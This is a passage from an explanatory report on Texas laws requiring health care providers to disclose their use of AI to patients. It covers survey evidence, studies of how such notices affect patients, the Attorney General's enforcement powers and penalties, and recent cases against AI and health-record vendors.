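The surveys also count different things. Physicians' most common use of AI, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which patients would never see and might not count as AI in their care. Only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis and 19% for drafting portal replies. A doctor counts as a user whether they use the software for every patient or for one a month.

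But patients also see more than one doctor, so the share of patients with at least one doctor who uses AI for documentation could be well above the share of doctors who use it. The survey found that 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. If a patient sees three doctors picked at random, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%.

The share who were not sure, 46%, is more informative because it can be interpreted on its own. Both surveys were national, though, so neither shows whether the Texas notices have made patients there better informed.

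Yam and colleagues found that 72% of Pew's respondents thought it extremely or very important to be told when AI is used. When asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to know about AI that analyzes scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% about AI that takes notes during the appointment, and 56% about AI that schedules it. SB 1188 covers scans and diagnosis, but only the broad reading of TRAIGA comes close to covering note-taking and scheduling.

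Physicians were less keen on more disclosure rules. Asked to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, they put additional disclosure requirements last on average and clear liability frameworks first. The question was about their own willingness to use the tools, so the ranking does not mean they oppose telling patients.

### How a notice affects patients' choices

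Telling patients that a doctor uses AI can make them less willing to seek that doctor's help. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) randomly assigned 1,762 U.S. adults to read one of four descriptions of the same imaginary doctor. On a scale from 0 to 1, intention to seek the doctor's help averaged 0.63 when the description stated that the doctor used no AI, 0.50 when it did not mention AI, 0.34 when it described moderate use and 0.30 when it described extensive use.

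These effects are large, and random assignment makes them credible as a measure of first impressions. But the respondents knew almost nothing else about the doctor, and the description they read used ChatGPT as its example of AI. A patient who has trusted the same doctor for ten years may react less strongly to a line about scan software.

The effect was much smaller when patients had an actual message to judge. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 people, mostly patients of the Duke University health system, replies to invented portal messages. Participants rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Labeling a reply as AI-written, whether or not it was, lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label,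 but 78% were still satisfied with replies labeled this way.

The amount of detail patients receive also affects whether they consent. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 103 patients of a New York medical center about AI scribes. With brief information, 81.6% consented, but only 55.3% did once they had details about the AI's features, data storage and corporate involvement. The sample was small and mostly college-educated, so the exact drop may not carry over to Texas. TRAIGA doesn't require clinics to disclose any of those details, and a clinic that wants patients to accept its scribe has a reason to leave them out.

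### A line in the intake paperwork

Critics argue that a notice of this kind informs nobody. Travis Gilly compares Texas with Illinois in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy, which exempts physicians, a line about AI amid unrelated intake paperwork does not count as consent. Gilly objects that Texas expressly approved such a line for its public hospitals.

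That criticism applies directly to SB 1964 but less to TRAIGA, which at least requires the notice to be conspicuous. TRAIGA's more serious problem is that it gives patients no right to refuse the AI, even if they read and understand the notice. Ashoo, a physician, calls this "disclosure without control". In the Pew survey, 53% of adults felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

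Those who favor a light duty can reasonably reply that doctors have used risk calculators and drug interaction alerts for years without telling patients, and that a right to veto each tool would be hard to carry out in a hospital where software screens every chart. Longer notices might not help either. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that bare disclosure means little to patients but that technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm them. A patient who objects can still leave. Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Comprehensive AI Governance Laws With Sector-Specific Healthcare Provisions* gives seeking care from a different provider as an example of a choice the notice lets patients make.

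That last argument works for someone choosing a dermatologist in Houston, but it is much weaker for a patient who is already in a hospital bed or lives in a county with one clinic. It also depends on the notice arriving in time to act on, and TRAIGA lets a provider give it at the end of the day's care. Louisiana's narrower rule avoids this timing problem. Since August 2026, according to Phelps Dunbar, health care professionals there must tell patients aloud before recording any part of an appointment for AI transcription. The rule does not cover AI that reads scans or summarizes charts, but it does give patients a chance to object before the recording starts.

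## How the Attorney General can enforce the rules, and what the office has done

A complaint that a clinic failed to tell patients about its use of AI can start two different procedures. Under SB 1188, the agency that regulates the provider must investigate, and the AG can also sue immediately. Under TRAIGA, the complaint goes to the AG, who must give the clinic 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

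Few patients will know to complain, though, because those who were never told about the software usually have no reason to suspect that a notice is missing. The first report may well come from an employee, or from a patient who finds that her records list an operation she never had.

### A complaint under SB 1188

The state's Health and Human Services Commission or the appropriate regulator, such as the Medical Board for a doctor, must investigate "any credible allegation" that a covered entity has violated the Act. If the entity violates it three or more times, the regulator may treat this as a breach of licensing law and suspend or revoke the license. The violations don't have to be of the same kind, so a doctor who twice kept records on a foreign server and once failed to disclose the use of AI could apparently lose their license.

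The AG does not have to wait for any of this. The Act lets the AG go to court for an injunction and for civil penalties, with no earlier agency finding, no warning and no cure period. The penalties have three caps:

- $5,000 for each negligent violation in a single year;
- $25,000 for each knowing or intentional violation in a single year;
- $250,000 for each violation that involved using patients' protected health information to make money, if the entity did so knowingly or intentionally.

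The Act sets no minimum penalty, so a court could find a violation and award the state very little. The lowest tier requires negligence, so a doctor who took reasonable care and still left someone out may owe no penalty, although the AG could ask for an injunction. The Act does not mention lawsuits by patients.

### A complaint under TRAIGA

TRAIGA requires the AG to run an online complaint form for consumers. When a complaint arrives through the form, the AG may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. As the statute is worded, this particular power depends on a complaint made through the form, so a newspaper story about a clinic would not trigger it, though a reader of the story could submit a complaint.

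If the AG then decides that the clinic has violated the Act, the office must notify the clinic in writing and name the provisions involved. The clinic has 60 days to cure the violation and send the AG a written statement that it has done so, has supplied documents showing how, and has changed its policies where necessary. If the clinic does all this in time, the AG may not sue.

Otherwise the penalties are much higher than under SB 1188, and they have minimums. A violation that the court considers curable, or a breach of the written promise in a cure statement, costs $10,000 to $12,000. An uncurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000. A continued violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The AG can also seek an injunction, attorney's fees and investigation costs.

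The clinic has several defenses, some oddly drafted. The Act presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", and the state may rebut that presumption. But the duty to tell patients does not mention reasonable care, so it is unclear whether the presumption helps a clinic that forgot to tell them.

A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through its own testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. Internal review counts too, but only if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Read literally, the feedback defense would cover a clinic that learned of its missing notices from a patient's complaint, even if it then did nothing.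 A court would probably try to avoid that result.

Licensing agencies have a much smaller role under TRAIGA than under SB 1188. They may act only after a court has found a violation and the AG has recommended further action. They can then suspend or revoke a license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. A clinic that cures a violation in time therefore faces no action from its licensing board under TRAIGA. Patients can't sue under the law.

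### A clinic that fails to tell 200 patients

Suppose a skin clinic with one doctor buys software in March to help her diagnose moles. By June she has used it on 200 patients without telling any of them, and nobody has updated the intake form.

SB 1188 clearly applies, because the use is diagnostic. TRAIGA applies on the broad reading of section 552.051(f), which covers software that patients never interact with. What the clinic or its doctor owes then depends mostly on how a court counts:

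| | Counted as one violation | Counted as 200 violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1188, negligent | Up to $5,000 | Up to $1 million |
| SB 1188, knowing or intentional | Up to $25,000 | Up to $5 million |
| TRAIGA, cured within 60 days | Nothing | Nothing |
| TRAIGA, curable but not cured | $10,000–12,000 | $2–2.4 million |
| TRAIGA, uncurable | $80,000–200,000 | $16–40 million |

SB 1188's wording leaves room to dispute whether failing to tell several patients is one violation or several. Its caps apply to a violation "regardless of how long the violation continues during that year", which fits a single failure that lasts from March to June. The law also requires disclosure to "the practitioner's patients" as a group. However, the state could argue that each patient was entitled to be told, and a busy clinic could afford to ignore a $5,000 cap for a full year of nondisclosure.

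The number of doctors also matters because the duty falls on practitioners. If five doctors had each seen 40 of the patients, even the lower count would give five violations and a negligence cap of $25,000. The counting method also affects the doctors' licenses. If each patient counts separately, a doctor reaches the three violations needed for discipline after three patients.

Under TRAIGA, the higher count looks more natural, because the provider owes the notice to "the recipient of the service or treatment", in the singular. The count also matters more under TRAIGA, because the statute sets minimum penalties. SB 1188 sets only maximums, so a judge who thinks $1 million is too much for an outdated intake form can award $10,000. Under TRAIGA, the penalties for 200 violations must total at least $2 million, even if the judge thinks that is too much.

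If the clinic ignored the AG's notice and the violation continued for another 90 days, daily penalties could add $180,000 to $3.6 million.

Curing a violation under TRAIGA doesn't clearly protect the doctor from a suit under SB 1188. She could argue that it does, because after a cure the AG "may not bring an action against the person", and the sentence doesn't specify which law the action is under. But the sentence is about violations of TRAIGA, and a court would probably limit it to them. The AG could then accept the clinic's cure under TRAIGA and sue the doctor under SB 1188 for the same 200 patients.

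### Whether a late notice is a cure

TRAIGA requires providers to give the notice by the date they first provide the service. By the time the AG writes to the skin clinic, that date has passed for all 200 patients. TRAIGA does not define "cure", so the state could argue that a missed deadline is uncurable. That would raise the minimum penalty per violation from $10,000 to $80,000.

The argument has some force, because a patient who hears about the software three months after the appointment has lost the chance to ask about it beforehand or go elsewhere.

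Late notice probably counts as a cure. The legislature gave the 60-day cure period to everyone who violates the chapter, and the duty to give notice is the only one in the chapter written specifically for health care providers. Nearly every failure to give notice will come to light after the deadline for giving it, so if late notice didn't count, the cure period would be useless to a clinic that had missed the deadline. This reading also fits the required contents of a cure statement, which include changes that will "reasonably prevent further violation".

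For the skin clinic, a cure would then mean writing to the 200 patients, correcting the intake form and sending the AG proof of both. The clinic would still face some risk, because the court decides whether a violation was curable, and only after the AG has sued.

### The Pieces facts under the three laws

Pieces advertised to hospitals that its summaries contained severe errors less than 0.001% of the time. Neither of the 2025 laws would prohibit another company from making the same claim on its website today.

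SB 1188's AI duties apply to practitioners, not software companies. A company like Pieces handles patient records, so it is probably a covered entity, and the Attorney General could sue it for storing those records abroad. But the Act has no rule about advertised error rates.

SB 1188 may require a doctor who relies on one of the product's summaries for a diagnosis to review it. A doctor who believes the error rate is 1 in 100,000 will probably review it quickly. If that rate is false, the duty still falls on the doctor, even though the company misled her. She could at least argue that trusting a published figure was not negligent.

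Under TRAIGA, a company like Pieces would be a "developer", meaning anyone who develops an AI system offered in Texas. The Act's bans on harmful AI apply to developers, but it doesn't require AI products to be accurate or their makers to advertise them honestly. The provider is responsible for giving patients notice.

That leaves the DTPA, which the AG also relied on in 2024, though it is unclear how well it fits claims made to large hospitals. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, describe the AG's position as very broad: the state may pursue a deceptive statement whether or not it reached, influenced or harmed a consumer. Under this reading, which is only the AG's own interpretation, it makes no difference that the buyers were hospitals.

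TRAIGA could still help the AG find such a claim. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) points out that the Act prohibits only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. If a patient complained that a hospital never told her about its AI summaries, the AG could require the hospital to hand over any metrics it uses to judge the software, which might include the vendor's advertised rate. If that rate looked doubtful, the office could take action against the vendor under the DTPA.

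What the AG may demand under TRAIGA resembles what Pieces agreed to disclose. Both cover the system's training data, intended use, known limits and performance metrics. Pieces must also explain how it calculated any metric it advertises. TRAIGA's list mentions only the metrics, although its last item, "any other relevant documentation", could cover the method. TRAIGA adds monitoring after deployment, and the settlement adds possible misuses.

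The bigger difference is that Pieces must give its documentation to the hospitals that use its product, even if no one complains. Under TRAIGA, the information goes to the AG after a complaint, and a hospital choosing between two products may never see it.

Legislators did not necessarily borrow from the settlement, despite the resemblance. AI developers were publishing model cards, which are short documents on training data, intended use and limits, well before 2024. Anyone drafting such a list would probably include the same items.

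### The cases so far

The AG's office has used SB 1188 in a case about parents' access to records, not AI. In October 2025, within two months of the Act taking effect, it reached an agreement with Austin Diagnostic Clinic. According to the Texas Attorney General, the clinic's system locked parents out of a child's account when the child turned 12, and parents and child then had to give repeated approvals before the parents could see anything. The office cited section 183.006(b), which entitles parents to immediate access. The clinic agreed to restore full, real-time access, except where the law restricts it. The announcement mentions no penalty.

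Two months later the office sued Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market* reports claims under the state's antitrust act and the DTPA, and Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, also lists a claim under the Texas Medical Records Privacy Act. Most of the suit is about competition. The rest alleges that, by default, the system Epic sells hospitals stops parents from seeing a child's medication lists, treatment notes and messages once the child is 12.

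Neither account lists SB 1188 among the legal claims, although the suit relies on parents' right to "complete and unrestricted access", a phrase from the Act. This is probably because the Act makes the covered entity that uses the record system responsible for giving parents access. The AG used the DTPA and other laws against the company that supplied the software, as he had with Pieces.

Epic called the suit "flawed and misguided" and said that doctors and health systems, not Epic, decide on parents' access. An AI vendor could make a similar defense, because SB 1188 requires the doctor to review the records. That defense would answer a claim that the vendor had broken the doctor's duty to review, but not a claim that it had lied about its error rate.

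The status of the Epic case a year later is unclear. Paxton's office dropped almost two dozen contentious suits after the November 2026 election. The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026) lists only a few of them, and the Epic case is not among those listed.

The office's largest AI case doesn't appear to use either of the 2025 laws. On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), which reviews the petition, lists two counts, one under the DTPA and one under a state law on children's online safety. Part of the DTPA count resembles the Pieces case because it accuses OpenAI of selling a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability".

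The state also alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm. TRAIGA prohibits this only when someone develops or deploys the AI in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage it. To sue under TRAIGA, the state would have had to give OpenAI 60 days to cure the violation and then prove that intention. A DTPA claim that OpenAI misdescribed its product's safety requires neither, but it carries a lower maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation.

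In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Texas is asking for far more than it got from Pieces, which could either explain its metrics or hire an auditor. According to *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026), the state wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing new models until a court-appointed evaluator approves them. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it favors policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

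The same month, Paxton opened an investigation of UnitedHealth over denied care. His office sent civil investigative demands to look for violations of the DTPA and other Texas laws, according to Parduhn (2026) in *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*. So the AG can demand documents from a health care company without first receiving a complaint through TRAIGA's online form.

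None of these matters concerns a practitioner who failed to review an AI record or a provider who failed to tell patients about AI. As of December 5, 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any action under section 183.005 or section 552.051(f). The lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody is enforcing the two sections, because a clinic that cures a TRAIGA violation in time never faces a lawsuit, and the Act does not require the AG to publish its notices.

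### What may change in 2027

Paxton leaves office in January 2027 after losing his race for the U.S. Senate. His successor is Nathan Johnson, a state senator from Dallas and the first Democrat to win the post in almost 30 years. In the Texas Tribune interview republished by The Gilmer Mirror, Johnson said that consumer protection and antitrust enforcement are among his most urgent priorities and that Paxton neglected them. That suggests the office will keep using the DTPA, though not necessarily in the same cases. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits.

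The AG has "enormous discretion" over which laws to enforce aggressively, according to Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist quoted in *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026). This discretion matters more for TRAIGA than for SB 1188. If Johnson doesn't enforce TRAIGA's notice requirements, nobody else can, whereas under SB 1188 the licensing agencies must still investigate credible allegations. Johnson will also inherit the Pieces assurance.

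The legislature may also change the rules. House Bill 914, by Representative Suleman Lalani, would extend TRAIGA's general disclosure duty from government agencies to businesses whose AI interacts with consumers. It would take effect on September 1, 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. Cobler (2026) reports in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature* that Democrats will control the House and Republicans the Senate, so the bill will need support from both parties.

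The bill would require a clinic with a chatbot to tell patients about it by the time they start typing. The current deadline is the end of the day.

The bill could also affect the dispute over section 552.051(f). If every business had to disclose AI that interacts with consumers, a health care duty limited to such AI would add little. Patients' lawyers could then argue that the subsection must also cover AI that works out of the patient's sight, such as software that reads scans.
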